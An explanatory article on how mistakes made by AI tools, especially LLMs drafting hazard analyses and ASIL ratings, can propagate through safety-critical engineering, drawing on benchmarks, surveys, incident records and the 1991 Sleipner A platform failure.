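# How errors from AI tools spread into safety-critical engineering and operation

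## What safety-critical engineering is and where AI tools enter it

Safety-critical engineering is the design, construction and running of systems whose failure can cause death, serious injury or major environmental damage. Examples are flight controls, car brakes, nuclear reactors, chemical plants, railway signals and radiation therapy machines. The engineers who build them work to written standards, usually under a regulator or a licensing board, and generally have to show that a system is safe before anyone may switch it on.

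Many engineers have started using AI tools in the last few years, meaning software based on a trained model that produces or checks engineering work, or helps to run a plant. Some of these tools are large language models (LLMs), which generate text, code or analysis in reply to a request. Others analyse camera images or predict when a bearing will wear out. Unlike conventional software, which follows rules that a programmer wrote, a trained model works from patterns in its training data, and nobody can predict which answers it will get wrong.

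### One pump, from hazard analysis to operation

Suppose a piston pump pushes a flammable liquid through a pipe that normally runs at a pressure of 10 bar and can bear 16. A piston pump keeps pushing even when the liquid has nowhere to go, so if someone shuts a valve further down the line, the pressure climbs by half a bar every second. An automatic shutdown guards against a burst. A sensor reads the pressure, a small computer compares the reading with a limit, and a switch cuts the power to the motor. The figures are invented, but the sequence from sensor to computer to switch is the usual one.

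| Stage | What the engineers do for the pump | What they hand on |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard analysis | Ask what could go wrong, and find that a closed valve could burst the pipe | Hazard log: hazards, causes, safeguards |
| Requirements | State that pressure must stay below 16 bar even if no operator reacts | Safety requirements specification |
| Design calculation | Work out at what pressure the shutdown must act | Calculation sheet, drawings, list of settings |
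| Control code | Program the comparison and the stop command | The program and its settings |
| Review and testing | Compare each document with the one before it; feed the sensor a false reading and watch the switch cut the power | Review records, test reports |
| Licensing | Argue to the regulator that the remaining risk is tolerable | Safety case: the argument and its evidence |
| Operation | Run, inspect and repair the pump | Logs and fault reports, which go back to the designers |

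Textbooks draw this sequence as the V-model, which runs down one arm from requirements to code and up the other through the tests. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) says the V-model's purpose is to find mistakes as early as possible, because mistakes found late cost far more to fix.

In the design calculation for the pump, the highest pressure in the pipe is the pressure at which the shutdown acts, plus the rate of pressure rise times the time the pump takes to stop. If the shutdown acts at 12 bar, the pressure rises at 0.5 bar per second, and the pump stops in 3 seconds, the peak is 12 + 0.5 × 3 = 13.5 bar.

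Now suppose that the designer, or an AI tool that looked the value up, took the 3 seconds from the data sheet of a smaller pump, and the real pump needs 10. The true peak is 17 bar. The programmer receives only the number 12 and codes it correctly. The tester sees the switch cut the power and signs. The safety case repeats 13.5 bar. Everyone after the designer has done their job properly with what they received, but four further documents depend on the wrong stopping time, and most of them do not mention it.

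### The vocabulary

A fault is a defect in a design, a part or a program, such as the 3 seconds on the calculation sheet. It can sit there harmlessly for as long as nobody closes the valve. An error, in the technical sense, is the wrong state inside the running system once something has activated the fault: the pressure is past 13.5 bar and the pump is still turning. A failure is the point at which the system no longer does what it is there to do, when the pressure passes 16 bar. (In ordinary speech "error" covers all of this, and engineers are not strict about it either.)

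The safety margin is the difference between the load a part will carry and the load it can bear. The pipe has a calculated margin of 2.5 bar but no actual margin, and this is a fairly common way for margins to be lost.

Layered protection means putting several barriers between a hazard and an accident, so that no single one has to be perfect. The pump might have an alarm that calls an operator, then the automatic shutdown, then a spring-loaded relief valve that opens by itself. If the shutdown and the relief valve each fail one time in a hundred, and for unrelated reasons, they fail together one time in ten thousand. Most of the very low accident rates that engineers claim come from multiplications like this one, and they depend heavily on the failures being unrelated.

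Engineers commonly use four methods to find the hazards in the first place:

- In a HAZOP (hazard and operability study) a team goes through the plant section by section and applies words such as "more", "no" or "reverse" to each flow, pressure and temperature. "More pressure" in the pump's outlet pipe leads to the closed valve.
- Failure mode and effects analysis starts from the parts. It lists the ways in which each one can fail and follows the effects upward, for instance from a stuck sensor to a shutdown that never acts.
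- Fault tree analysis runs the other way, from the accident down to the combinations of causes that could produce it, and attaches probabilities where it can.
- STPA (system-theoretic process analysis) looks at commands. It asks which ones would be dangerous if a controller or a person gave them at the wrong moment, too late or not at all, even with every part in working order.

### Producing, checking and acting

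AI tools can enter at every row of the table, in three roles: producing engineering work, checking it, and acting in operation.

Most current examples come from the producing role. *Implementing AI in structural engineering*, guidance from Britain's Institution of Structural Engineers (IStructE), lists tools that find relevant design codes, help build finite element models (which calculate stresses by dividing a structure into small pieces), help design structural elements and write reports. AI tools also write engineering software. *How AI helps civil engineers analyze large land parcels*, an article from the American Society of Civil Engineers (ASCE, 2026), describes a firm with its own software for laying out solar farms. Adding electrical components to such software might have taken a few quarters two years earlier, but it takes weeks or even days with AI writing the code. A mistake in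 that software would recur in every site the firm designs with it. *Is Vibe Coding the Future?* (Uddin, 2026) warns of "silent failures" in construction-safety programs that LLMs write for people who cannot code, where the program runs but its safety arithmetic is wrong.

For the checking role, ASCE (2025) reports on a Californian engineering firm that used AI to check 3D models of a utility's existing power structures for code compliance, structural integrity and real loads. The firm cut modelling time by up to 75% and avoided unnecessary pole replacements. The article gives these cost-related results but not the number of weak poles the tool passed as sound, which is the figure that matters for safety.

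An AI tool used in operation affects the plant directly or through the information that operators rely on. *Harnessing AI for a safer world*, from Engineering X, a programme of Britain's Royal Academy of Engineering, mentions tools that predict equipment failures so that crews can make repairs in time. Driver assistance is the most familiar case. At what the car industry calls Level 2, the software steers and controls speed while the driver stays ready to take over. At Level 3, drivers may disengage until the car prompts them to take over.

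The roles differ most in how quickly a mistake causes harm. A mistake in work that an AI tool produced or checked can go unnoticed for years, until a rare event triggers it. The ACEC Research Institute's *Leading Through AI Risk* (2026), from the research arm of an American association of engineering firms, points out that people expect bridges and water plants to perform for decades. That leaves a long time to find a fault, though nobody may be looking. But if an AI controller closes the wrong valve, the pump raises the pressure in the pipe from 10 bar to 16 in 12 seconds. In a tightly coupled plant, where trouble in one part quickly reaches the next, neighbouring equipment may be affected soon afterwards. The roles can also overlap, because a mistake in a control program written by an LLM can go unnoticed for years, like any design fault, and then do its damage in seconds.

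In *Culture Clashes*, a paper for SAE, the society of car and aerospace engineers, Thomas and Wagner (2026) sort the uses of LLMs differently, by how much the model does on its own, how much its output matters, and how easily a person can inspect the result. By the last measure, a drafted report looks safer than a controller, but people may not actually inspect it.

### How many engineers use them

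Surveys of AI use in architecture, engineering and construction give figures from about a quarter to nearly nine in ten, mostly because they asked different questions. The Engineering Management Institute's *The Present & Future of Work in Engineering & Architecture* (2026) found that 88% of the more than 300 professionals it surveyed in these fields use AI tools at work, but only 21% use them daily. Bluebeam, which sells software to these fields, surveyed 1,000 people in them and found that 27% use AI "in their operations", as ASCE (2025) reported. *A transformative era* (undated), from the National Council of Structural Engineers Associations (NCSEA), found that almost 30% of American structural engineers use AI weekly or daily. It seems clearer that use is growing. The *AI in commercial property and construction report 2026* (2026), from the Royal Institution of Chartered Surveyors (RICS),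 found that the share of construction organisations with no AI use had fallen by more than a third in a year.

Almost none of these figures distinguish using AI for a stress calculation from using it for an email. The survey that comes closest is summarised in *Key takeaways the impact of AI on built environment white paper*, a page from the vendor Seequent. It found that nearly half of the organisations automate documentation with AI and 40% use it to optimise design and engineering. Individual engineers may have taken up AI tools faster than their firms have, which would fit all these numbers. The ACEC Research Institute describes a similar pattern, in which firms adopt AI through individual experiments, often without comprehensive rules. It bases this on a literature review and 21 interviews, and does not claim to measure how common the pattern is.

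The construction surveys do not cover car or aircraft makers. The evidence for those industries shows what AI is used for, but not how widely it is used. Thomas and Wagner write that better models have made it attractive to apply LLMs to almost every task in engineering safety-critical systems. The National Academies list self-driving vehicles and avionics among the applications of deep learning. Nuclear plants are a separate case, where AI-written licence documents are in dispute.

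In an Omni Calculator survey of over 400 American engineers and students, nearly nine in ten said they verify AI results before relying on them, according to Allwork.Space's *86% of U.S. Engineers Use AI but Only 6% Fully Trust It* (2026). The figure is self-reported and comes from a company that makes calculators, and it doesn't measure how many mistakes the checking catches.

### How rare a failure has to be

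Nobody can make a system perfectly safe. The National Academies define risk by how often harm occurs and how severe it is, and call a system safe when its risk is below the level that society tolerates. Standards turn this tolerable risk into targets called safety integrity levels, which range from SIL 1 (perhaps a traffic light) to SIL 4 (the computers that fly an aircraft).

In 2022 the fatality risk on commercial jets was 0.11 per million sectors, a sector being one flight from take-off to landing. That is one fatal accident in about nine million flights, so a person who flew once a day could expect to go about 25,000 years before being in one. For critical subsystems, the same chapter cites failure rates below 10⁻⁹, or one in a billion, which standards normally count per hour of operation. It compares this with ImageNet, a well-known image recognition test on which a 5% error rate counts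 as excellent. (The chapter writes the target as 99.99999999%, which has one nine too many for 10⁻⁹, but this doesn't affect the argument.) The committee considers the gap "essentially impossible to bridge through statistical learning alone."

The ImageNet figure is old and models have improved a great deal since, but even for a better model, a test score cannot show that errors are as rare as safety-critical work requires. If a tool answers 1,000 questions without a mistake, we can say with 95% confidence only that its error rate is below about 3 in 1,000. Showing a rate below one in a billion per hour in the same way would take three billion hours of faultless running, or about 340,000 years. A score is also an average that counts a misspelt heading and a wrong stopping time equally. It measures performance only on the test questions, and a trained model is least reliable on inputs unlike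 its training data.

One can fairly object that the billion-to-one target applies to the finished safety function and not to a tool that drafts documents for people to check. That is right, and for a drafting tool the useful quantity is the number of faults that survive checking:

faults left = N × p × (1 − c)

where N is the number of safety-relevant items, p the share that the tool gets wrong and c the share of wrong items that the checkers catch. With 2,000 items, a tool that is right 98% of the time and checkers who catch 90% of its mistakes, 4 faults remain. Improve the tool to 99.5% and only 1 remains, provided the checkers stay as sharp as before. If they relax and catch 60%, it is 4 again.

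The engineering firm Walter P Moore tried a model on the exam that American engineers take for their licence. It scored about 70%, roughly what Dan Reynolds, who leads the firm's AI work, would expect from a graduate engineer. He told ASCE that a model that is right 98% of the time would only make the other 2% harder to find. Under some standards, engineers therefore need evidence about the tool itself, called tool qualification, before they may skip the full check.

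### The record of incidents so far

Six web and news searches on 4 December 2026 found no documented injury or death traced to AI-written engineering work, and no disciplinary ruling against an engineer over such work. The searches did not cover AI incident databases or accident investigators' files, which may well contain a case.

The closest thing to a regulator's decision concerns drugs. In *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), a warning letter dated 2 April 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration told a small Michigan manufacturer that it had used AI agents to write its product specifications, procedures and production records without properly reviewing them. The firm had also distributed products without process validation, the legally required evidence that a manufacturing process works as intended. It explained that the AI agent had never told it about the requirement. The letter mentions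 no injury, and AI was not the only problem, since the letter also describes insects and filth in the building. Engineering reviewers still face a similar risk, because nothing in a document points to a step that the tool left out.

In an ethics case from the US National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), an engineer gave AI-drafted design documents only a high-level review. The client then found misaligned dimensions and missing safety features that local rules required. This would count as a near miss if it were an incident record, but it is an anonymised case for discussion.

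A survey by the company Tradesafe gives much more alarming numbers. EHS Today's *Is AI Causing Safety Errors?* (2026) reports that 36% of workers had encountered AI-generated safety documents with outdated requirements, vague instructions, wrong information or missing steps, and 20% had witnessed an "adverse outcome" associated with such a mistake. Only 23% of safety professionals said that these documents get an independent review. The article gives no sample size and does not define "adverse outcome", so the 20% could include anything from lost time to an injury. That figure justifies further investigation but is weak evidence of how often such mistakes lead to serious harm.

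CBS News' *Use of AI backfires on an expert witness at trial* cites a database of more than 1,300 known instances of AI-invented material in American legal proceedings since 2023. Lawyers are probably not that much more careless than engineers, but their mistakes are more likely to become known. A court filing is usually public and an opponent has every reason to look for errors in it, while a calculation sheet stays in a firm's files and the people who find a mistake in it usually just correct it.

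Reporting schemes catch only part of this. CROSS-UK, Britain's official scheme for confidential reports on structural and fire safety, is voluntary (IStructE, *CROSS-UK named as the official Voluntary Occurrence Reporting System for building safety*, 2025). It has published over 1,000 reports in twenty years, and IStructE's *What we're learning from CROSS* lists poor quality assurance and checking among the recurring themes. Such schemes can reveal faults in conventional software. For example, CROSS (2026) describes a structural analysis program that had the wrong properties for a steel section. If an LLM had given the wrong value to a single engineer, the report might have shown only that the engineer used an incorrect figure, because few firms record which tool wrote which line.

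Most AI-drafted designs are also at most a few years old, so many of their faults, if they have any, will not yet have been exposed by a storm or a closed valve. The lack of recorded cases therefore rules out little. The searches would probably have found a major accident that investigators openly blamed on an AI tool, but not scattered smaller ones filed under design error or inadequate checking.

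## Mistakes in AI-generated hazard analysis

In the pump example, a wrong stopping time made the shutdown act too late. A mistake one stage earlier, in the hazard analysis, could leave the pipe with no shutdown. If the HAZOP team, or the LLM that drafts its worksheet, never records that a closed valve can burst the pipe, nobody will set a pressure limit or calculate, program or test a shutdown. Testing won't reveal the omission, because testers check the system against its requirements, and none of them will cover this hazard. Engineers will also be able to argue truthfully in the safety case that the design controls every hazard in the log, because this one was never logged.

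Hazard analysis is therefore the earliest point at which a mistake can enter, and also the widest, since every later document takes its list of dangers from it. (The pump would probably get its relief valve anyway, because pressure codes usually demand one. Familiar hazards often have a second chance of this kind. Unusual ones mostly don't, and they are a large part of the reason for holding a workshop.)

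An LLM's draft can omit a hazard, rate a risk wrongly, or include an invented hazard or safeguard. An invented hazard wastes some of the reviewers' time. An invented safeguard is worse, because a team that believes in a relief valve the plant doesn't have will rate the risk lower, though anyone who checks the drawing can catch the error. Reviewers can check a wrong rating against the scenario listed with it, but when a hazard is omitted, they have nothing in the draft to check.

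### What a wrong rating removes

The car industry has unusually explicit rules for turning a hazard into a rating. Under ISO 26262, its standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems, engineers carry out a hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA) and give each hazardous event three scores:

- Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries).
- Exposure runs from E0 to E4 and reflects how often the car is in the situation.
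- Controllability runs from C0 to C3, and a higher number means less control. At C1 at least 99% of drivers could avoid the harm, and at C3 fewer than 90% could.

A table in the standard converts the three scores into an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A to D, or into QM ("quality management"), which means ordinary quality control is enough. As long as no score is zero, the table is equivalent to adding the three scores. A sum of 10 gives D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B, 7 gives A, and anything lower gives QM.

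Take a car that can accelerate by itself in city traffic. Someone could die (S3), cars spend much of their time in city traffic (E4), and many drivers would not react in time (C3). The sum is 10, so the level is D. Now suppose that an LLM reasons that the driver will simply brake, and puts down C1. The sum is 8 and the level is B. The engineers downstream receive only the letter, and it changes what ISO 26262 asks of them:

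| | ASIL D | ASIL B |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous random hardware failures | Below 10⁻⁸ per hour | Below 10⁻⁷ per hour, as a recommendation |
| Share of hardware failures that must not cause the hazard on their own | 99% | 90%, as a recommendation |
| Tests showing that each condition in a software decision matters by itself | Highly recommended | Recommended |
| Final safety assessment | By someone outside the department | Optional, by a different person |

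In a fleet of a million cars, each driven 400 hours a year, the hardware limit at ASIL D allows 4 dangerous failures a year and the limit at ASIL B allows 40. A car built to ASIL B also gets less testing and a less independent assessor, even though the assessor is one of the last people able to question the C1 controllability rating. The standard partly guards against this by requiring an independent review of the hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA), whatever level it produces. But if the wrong rating gets through that review, the later checks will confirm that the car meets ASIL B.

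A hazard rated QM (quality management) stays in the log, but ISO 26262 then requires no safety measures against it, so in practice the rating has almost the same effect as missing the hazard.

### SAFARI, a test on real car projects

*SAFARI* (Wu, Wang et al., 2026) tested how well LLMs make these judgements. It used 3,000 HARA cases from industrial car projects, which certified safety engineers had produced in workshops. Two engineers reviewed each case for the benchmark and agreed on about 90% of the entries, and a senior colleague settled the rest. Every case concerns the same malfunction, unrequested drive force, but the road, weather, speeds and surrounding traffic vary.

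The nine models (two from OpenAI, one from Google and six from Chinese companies) had to describe the hazard and then score it. Each did this under two prompting methods, both of which showed it the same three similar solved cases. With few-shot prompting, the model answered directly, while chain-of-thought prompting required it to write out its reasoning first.

The best result for the ASIL was a macro-F1 of 0.261, from GPT-5.5 with few-shot prompting. To calculate macro-F1, one takes each level separately and works out the precision P (of the cases the tool put at this level, the share that belong there) and the recall R (of the cases that belong there, the share the tool found). The two combine into

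F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

and macro-F1 is the plain average of F1 over all the levels. A rare level therefore counts as much as a common one. Imagine 100 cases, of which 70 are QM and 10 each are A, B and C. A tool that answers QM every time is right 70% of the time. Its F1 is 0.82 for QM and zero for the other three, so its macro-F1 is only 0.21. A perfect tool would score 1. GPT-5.5's score is uncomfortably close to that of the tool that always gives the same answer, at least for this invented mix of cases.

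The direction of the mistakes matters more for safety than the average. Of the cases the experts had rated A, B or C, the models wrongly rated 14.9% as QM with few-shot prompting and 41.0% when they wrote out their reasoning. For level C, the highest in the data, the share rose from 10.8% to 39.2%.

This result is surprising because written-out reasoning helps models with many other tasks. Controllability is probably involved. GPT-5.5's macro-F1 on controllability fell from 0.216 to 0.058 when it wrote out its reasoning. Under ISO 26262, a controllability score of C0 makes any case QM, so reasoning that concludes the driver will always brake in time would lead to a QM rating. Accuracy, the share of right answers, would not have revealed the problem. It rose for most of the models, presumably because QM is so common in the data that choosing it more often produces more right answers. An engineer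 who asks for written reasoning to make the rating easier to check may therefore get a worse rating with a more persuasive argument for it.

The appendix compares the models with a short set of hand-written rules. For example, the rules give S3 whenever a pedestrian or cyclist is involved, and C2 whenever the other road user is within the safe distance or nobody is in the driver's seat. With nine models and two prompting methods there are 18 set-ups to compare:

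| Score | Rules, macro-F1 | Best LLM, macro-F1 | LLM set-ups that the rules beat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | 0.444 | 0.514 | 12 of 18 |
| Exposure | 0.113 | 0.318 | 0 of 18 |
| Controllability | 0.145 | 0.216 | 13 of 18 |
| ASIL | 0.171 | 0.261 | 5 of 18 |

A two-line rule did better on controllability than most of the LLM set-ups, which suggests that the models gained little from the details of the traffic situation. The rules also performed badly, so they are not a suitable replacement.

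Wu and colleagues conclude that the models are better at describing hazards than at rating them, but this is true of only some parts of the description. The models identified the people at risk almost perfectly, with scores mostly above 0.9 out of 1, but the best score for whether the chain of events was right and fitted the scenario was 0.20. In one printed example, a car is on an urban road with another vehicle 33 metres ahead. The experts' description has the road going downhill, while the model's leaves out the slope and the distance and calls the road straight. The printed scenario mentions neither a slope nor a straight road, so the model may have had no information about the slope, but it still added that the road was straight.

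These numbers are only a rough guide, because the benchmark covers one malfunction, its labels are uneven, and it contains no case at level D, where a mistake would matter most. Stronger models have appeared since. Models also err on the side of caution. In the printed example of a controllability mistake, the experts gave C1 and level B, while the model gave C3 and level D, the reverse of the car example above. The models also received only a few lines about the car, while workshop participants know far more about it. Even so, a newer model would have to be far better before engineers could use its ASIL without an expert working it out again.

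### HAZOP, STPA, fault trees and failure modes

*Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) compared HAZOP worksheets from four LLMs (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, a Llama model and a Gemini model) with one prepared by an expert. All four models received the same piping diagram and prompt. They all scored above 86% on similarity to the expert's worksheet, but only 19% to 37% of the scenarios made sense as hazard scenarios. The similarity scores mostly show that the models had learnt what a HAZOP worksheet looks like, and a reviewer who skims the pages would get a similarly favourable impression.

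The safeguards the models proposed were heavily biased towards procedures. For the pump, that would mean an instruction to check the valve before starting, whereas an engineer would want a relief valve that works even if everyone forgets to check. A draft can therefore include the right hazard and still leave the plant weakly protected. These were 2024-generation models working from a single diagram, and newer ones may well do better.

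ChatGPT can list component failures instead of hazards, a mistake that is easy to overlook. *Using ChatGPT for STPA*, a 2024 presentation on an MIT website, describes an early example that is now dated. The user uploaded the STPA handbook and asked for the hazards of a telecommunications satellite. The response stated that it followed the handbook, but it listed items such as a malfunction of the thermal control system. In STPA, a hazard is a dangerous state of the whole system, whatever its cause. A list of component failures will tend to leave out the accidents that STPA is meant to find.

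Siddique (2026), in *The Competence Shadow*, cites another experiment from 2024, by Charalampidou, Zeleskidis and Dokas, in which experts had to correct about half of the unsafe control actions that ChatGPT-4 generated. Kaya, Bovell and Sujan (2025), in *Large language models powered system safety assessment*, had ChatGPT and Gemini carry out an STPA without human help, and found weaknesses in both. Siddique also reports, without giving figures, that results varied significantly between categories of hazard in a benchmark Dokas published in 2026, so a good result in one category is weak evidence of a good result in another.

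The choice of model also makes a large difference. In *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026), models from five vendors each ran a standard STPA on the same three hardware systems, and their thoroughness varied more than threefold. A longer list isn't necessarily better, but an engineer who uses only one model can't tell from its list whether another model would have produced one three times as long.

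An omission can be easier to see in a fault tree. *Impact of Generative AI (Large Language Models) on the PRA model construction* (2024), a paper on probabilistic risk assessment, describes a request to Microsoft's Copilot for the fault tree of a system that works only if at least two of its three components, A, B and C, work. Such a system fails when A and B fail, when A and C fail, or when B and C fail. Copilot's tree omitted the last pair. If each component independently has a 1 in 100 chance of failing, the system's chance of failure is about 3 in 10,000, but the tree gives about 2 in 10,000.

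Small fault trees are easy to check, but real ones are larger. The 126 trees in *JFTA-Bench* (2026) have 140 nodes on average. The benchmark tests whether models can trace a malfunction through an existing tree, which sounds easier than building one. DeepSeek-V3.2, the best of the open-source models, succeeded 41.4% of the time.

Failure mode and effects analysis has attracted the most research. Gangopadhyay, Adler and colleagues (2026), in *From Safety Documentation to Safety Knowledge Support*, reviewed 90 papers on LLMs in safety engineering, 29 of which dealt with this method. Analysts using it often score each fault's severity, occurrence and difficulty of detection from 1 to 10 and multiply the scores, so a fault scored 9, 3 and 4 gets a priority number of 108. If a model guesses 2 instead of 4 for detection without evidence, the number drops to 54 and the fault moves down the priority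 list. Gangopadhyay and colleagues want experts to treat such scores as candidates for review.

Across the studies that relied mainly on prompting, the same review found that the AI tools missed rare hazards, produced generic or duplicate entries and proposed weak countermeasures. One cause is that a company's knowledge of its own product is in its test reports and complaint files, which public training data is unlikely to contain. Better models alone will not fix that, although giving the model access to the files might help.

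### The case for using them anyway

The case for LLMs in hazard analysis is better than these numbers suggest if the models do only part of the job. In an early experiment, reported in *Can Large Language Models assist in Hazard Analysis?* (Diemert and Weber, 2023), a human analyst asked ChatGPT about possible causes of hazards in three increasingly complex versions of a simple system. Siddique reports that about 64% of the responses contained useful information. That is a respectable rate for brainstorming, since the analyst can discard the rest.

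In *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models*, Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2023) applied STPA with ChatGPT to a car's automatic emergency brake and to a system that manages electricity demand. They judged ChatGPT inadequate without human intervention, but found that with careful design it "may outperform human experts". They also found its output more conservative and less comprehensive, so the study leaves open whether ChatGPT does better than experts overall.

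Most comparisons cannot easily show a model beating the experts, because they use the experts' own analysis as the answer key. If a model finds a real hazard that the workshop overlooked, the extra entry counts as a mistake in a similarity score. The published figures therefore probably understate what the models contribute, by an unknown amount.

AI tools also appeal because they could save time. Hazard lists often require expert workshops and several rounds of review, which can become a bottleneck, according to Fraunhofer IIS's *From “ChatGPT, list hazards” to Reliable Hazard Identification*. In the HAZOP study, the cheapest model produced a worksheet for about one cent, and the most productive one wrote some 34 scenarios per worksheet. If a reviewer needs five minutes for each scenario, sorting all 34 takes under three hours. At the study's validity rates, about 6 to 13 of them would be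 sensible, and the review is worth the time if one of those is new. Some vendors claim savings of 60 to 80% in certification effort, as Siddique notes, but these are sales figures, and shortening workshops to save time may mean that hazards are missed.

Human analysts are also an imperfect standard. Siddique argues that five experienced engineers would draw five different fault trees for the same system. He gives no measurement to support this, but few people who have taken part in a HAZOP would dispute it. In the car benchmark, the two reviewers disagreed on roughly a tenth of the entries, even though they were reviewing existing answers, which makes agreement easier than starting from scratch.

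All this favours having the team make its own list first and then ask the model what is missing. Dismissing an invented hazard then takes a few minutes, and the team may already have listed a hazard that the model omits. If the model writes the first draft, the team starts from a list that lacks the hazards the model missed, and the draft may also narrow the reviewers' search.

### Why nobody can verify that the list is complete

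A reviewer can check an ASIL against the standard's table and a safeguard against the drawing, but has no complete list of hazards to check an analysis against. Siddique points out that no one can verify before a system goes into service whether an analysis has found every failure that could cause harm. Incidents reveal new failure modes, often years after the design decisions, and companies tend to keep their incident records private.

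Engineers can verify that they followed the method. A HAZOP team, for example, can show that it applied every guide word to every pipe. An AI tool can easily produce this kind of evidence. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* includes an analysis in which a hazard-analysis tool examined itself. All 15 hazards were linked to at least one unsafe control action, and all 156 unsafe control actions were linked to a hazard and a safety constraint. The paper points out that the program creates these links by construction. The figures would have been the same if there had been a sixteenth hazard that nobody thought of.

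A method biologists use to count fish can also estimate how many hazards an analysis has missed. Two teams analyse the same plant separately. In one example, the first team finds 40 hazards, the second finds 30, and 24 are on both lists. The second team has therefore found 24 of the first team's 40, or 60%. If it found the same share of all hazards, the total is 30 ÷ 0.6 = 50. Together the teams have found 40 + 30 − 24 = 46, so about 4 are still missing.

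The estimate depends on the teams working independently and on every hazard being about equally easy to find. Neither condition holds very well. Both teams will find the closed valve, and both may miss the same unusual combination of a maintenance error and a cold night. This makes the overlap between their findings too large and the estimate of missed hazards too low. Two LLMs trained on much the same text could agree almost completely, which would bring the estimate close to zero.

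## Mistakes in design calculations and simulation

Once a hazard is in the log, engineers have to calculate what the design needs to withstand it, such as how much pressure a pipe must bear and how thick its wall has to be. For anything much more complicated than a pipe, they usually use finite element analysis, which gives an approximate answer. The quality of the approximation depends on how they divide the structure into small elements and represent the materials, supports and loads, but the analysis still produces a full set of plausible numbers when they choose badly.

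Ramsay (2016) recounts that in the early 1970s John Robinson, later a founder of the simulation association NAFEMS, observed that coding and modelling errors were common and that a "computer-aided catastrophe" was only a matter of time. Such a catastrophe came in 1991, and it involved conventional software. The case shows in unusual detail how a wrong number can get through a competent design office, though it is not evidence of how often AI tools make mistakes.

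### The loss of Sleipner A

Sleipner A was a gas platform for the North Sea. Norwegian Contractors built its base for the state oil company Statoil as a concrete structure 110 metres high, made of 24 hollow cells. Four of the cells rose as shafts to carry the deck. There were 32 small triangular gaps, called tricells, where the cells met. These were open at the top, so seawater filled them and pushed on their walls from inside.

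The base had to survive its highest water pressure before it reached the gas field, because fitting the deck meant lowering it about 20 metres deeper than it would sit in operation. On 23 August 1991, in a fjord near Stavanger, the builders were about 5 metres short of the planned depth when a tricell wall failed and water rushed into one of the shafts. The pumps could not keep up. The 22 people on board escaped, but the base sank within 18 minutes and imploded on the way down. *Failure of an Offshore Platform* (Collins, Vecchio and colleagues, 2000) puts the total loss at about $700 million.

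The error began in the global analysis, a 23,000-element model of the whole base. Oil & Gas Journal's *Statoil Cites Design Errors in Sleipner Structure Loss* (1991) reported from Statoil's investigation that the analysis gave shear forces (forces that push one slice of a wall past the next) around the tricells at only 53% of their correct value. An extract from a report by SINTEF, a Norwegian research institute, attributes the error to an inaccurate finite element approximation of the tricell. The team had used NASTRAN, a popular program, which apparently solved the inaccurate model correctly.

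The engineers also overestimated how much shear the wall could carry. They followed the Norwegian concrete code of 1977, which overstated how much compression increases a wall's shear strength. According to the code, the wall would fail under a 120-metre head of water (the pressure at the bottom of a column that high), but it failed at about 65 metres. The design load was 70 metres with a safety factor of 1.5, so the wall should have held up to 105 metres.

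If the 120 metres came from correct shear forces, the wall would have passed the code check even with those forces, since 120 is more than 105. Statoil's team also concluded that correct forces alone would not have led to a correct design, but their reason was that the joint at the corner of the tricell needed its own detailed analysis, which nobody had done.

The design software compared force with strength at several thousand locations under several hundred load cases, and picked out the critical ones for the engineers to check by hand. This was a sensible use of their time, but the software made the selection using the same numbers that the hand checks were supposed to test, and it left out the ends of the tricell walls. The calculated force was 53% of the true value, and the calculated strength was 120 ÷ 65, or 185%, of the true value. If the two errors simply multiply, a wall about to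 break would appear to be using 0.53 ÷ 1.85, or about 29%, of its strength.

More steel could still have saved the base. Stirrups, the bars that tie the two faces of a wall together against shear, stopped just below the place where the wall failed. Bars with T-shaped heads crossed the corner, but they were only about a metre long, too short to help much in a wall without stirrups. Collins and Vecchio's team at the University of Toronto calculated that carrying the stirrups higher, or making the T-headed bars half a metre longer, would have raised the water head the wall could withstand by about 20 metres, to about 85 metres. The wall would then have withstood the 70 metres of head during deck-fitting with a safety factor of 1.2 instead of 1.5, and the design mistake would probably have gone unnoticed.

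The technical explanation is well supported. The Toronto model predicted failure at 62 metres, close to the 65 metres at which the structure failed in the fjord, and Norwegian Contractors commissioned full-scale trials of eight test sections that confirmed the causes, according to Draugen Industriminne's *The Sleipner sinking and Draugen* (2018). The firm's quality assurance, which Collins and colleagues call expensive and very formal, had caught none of these problems. Statoil found that the design team had relied on the global analysis and rarely evaluated its results independently, and that the computer had sized the parts without enough control of the separate steps.

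There is more dispute about whether anyone made a mistake in the ordinary sense. Wackers (2004), in *Resonating Cultures*, accepts the technical findings but concludes that the design team made no error. Its rules left room for judgement, its work passed the checks, and the firm had already delivered eleven such bases. On this view, the faults became obvious only after the sinking, when investigators knew where to look. Statoil also wanted a specific, correctable cause so that it could rebuild quickly, and the liability case concentrated on the contractor. Wackers is right about hindsight, and his account usefully corrects the professor who told him that any second-year student with a slide rule would have seen the mistake.

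Still, engineers could have checked the shear force by hand. When water presses evenly on a wall between two similar supports, each support takes half the load, regardless of how the finite element mesh is drawn. Ramsay Maunder Associates' *NBC Number 06* (2016), an exercise based on the accident, says that engineers can often predict from experience where the critical sections will be, and it treats the tricell's shear force as something they can calculate in advance. A student could probably have caught the error in minutes, but only if someone had thought to check that wall.

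The engineers designed the replacement by hand, returning to the slide-rule methods of twenty years earlier, because finding every flaw in the software would have taken too long and each day of delay meant lost gas production worth perhaps $1 million. By the time the new computer results arrived, the design was complete and most of the structure had been built. The deck was attached to the new base in April 1993.

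### Modelling and database errors in ordinary buildings

A SINTEF paper, *Lessons to be Learned from the Sleipner Accident* (1997), recommended that software makers build in automatic warnings about the risk of errors. A warning can catch a badly shaped element fairly easily, but it is much harder to write one for a well-shaped element that represents the wrong material.

Building Engineer's *Cross Report* reprints a case from the confidential reporting scheme CROSS about a large British house, where a blockwork wall stood on a concrete slab with no wall directly below. To save time, as IStructE explains, the designers modelled the blockwork as thin concrete. When they passed the slab to a second program to size its reinforcement, that program treated the wall as a very stiff beam, as deep as the wall was high. It therefore calculated that the wall helped hold up the slab, when the wall only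 added weight. The builders put in about half the necessary reinforcement, and the mistake was discovered when the wall cracked.

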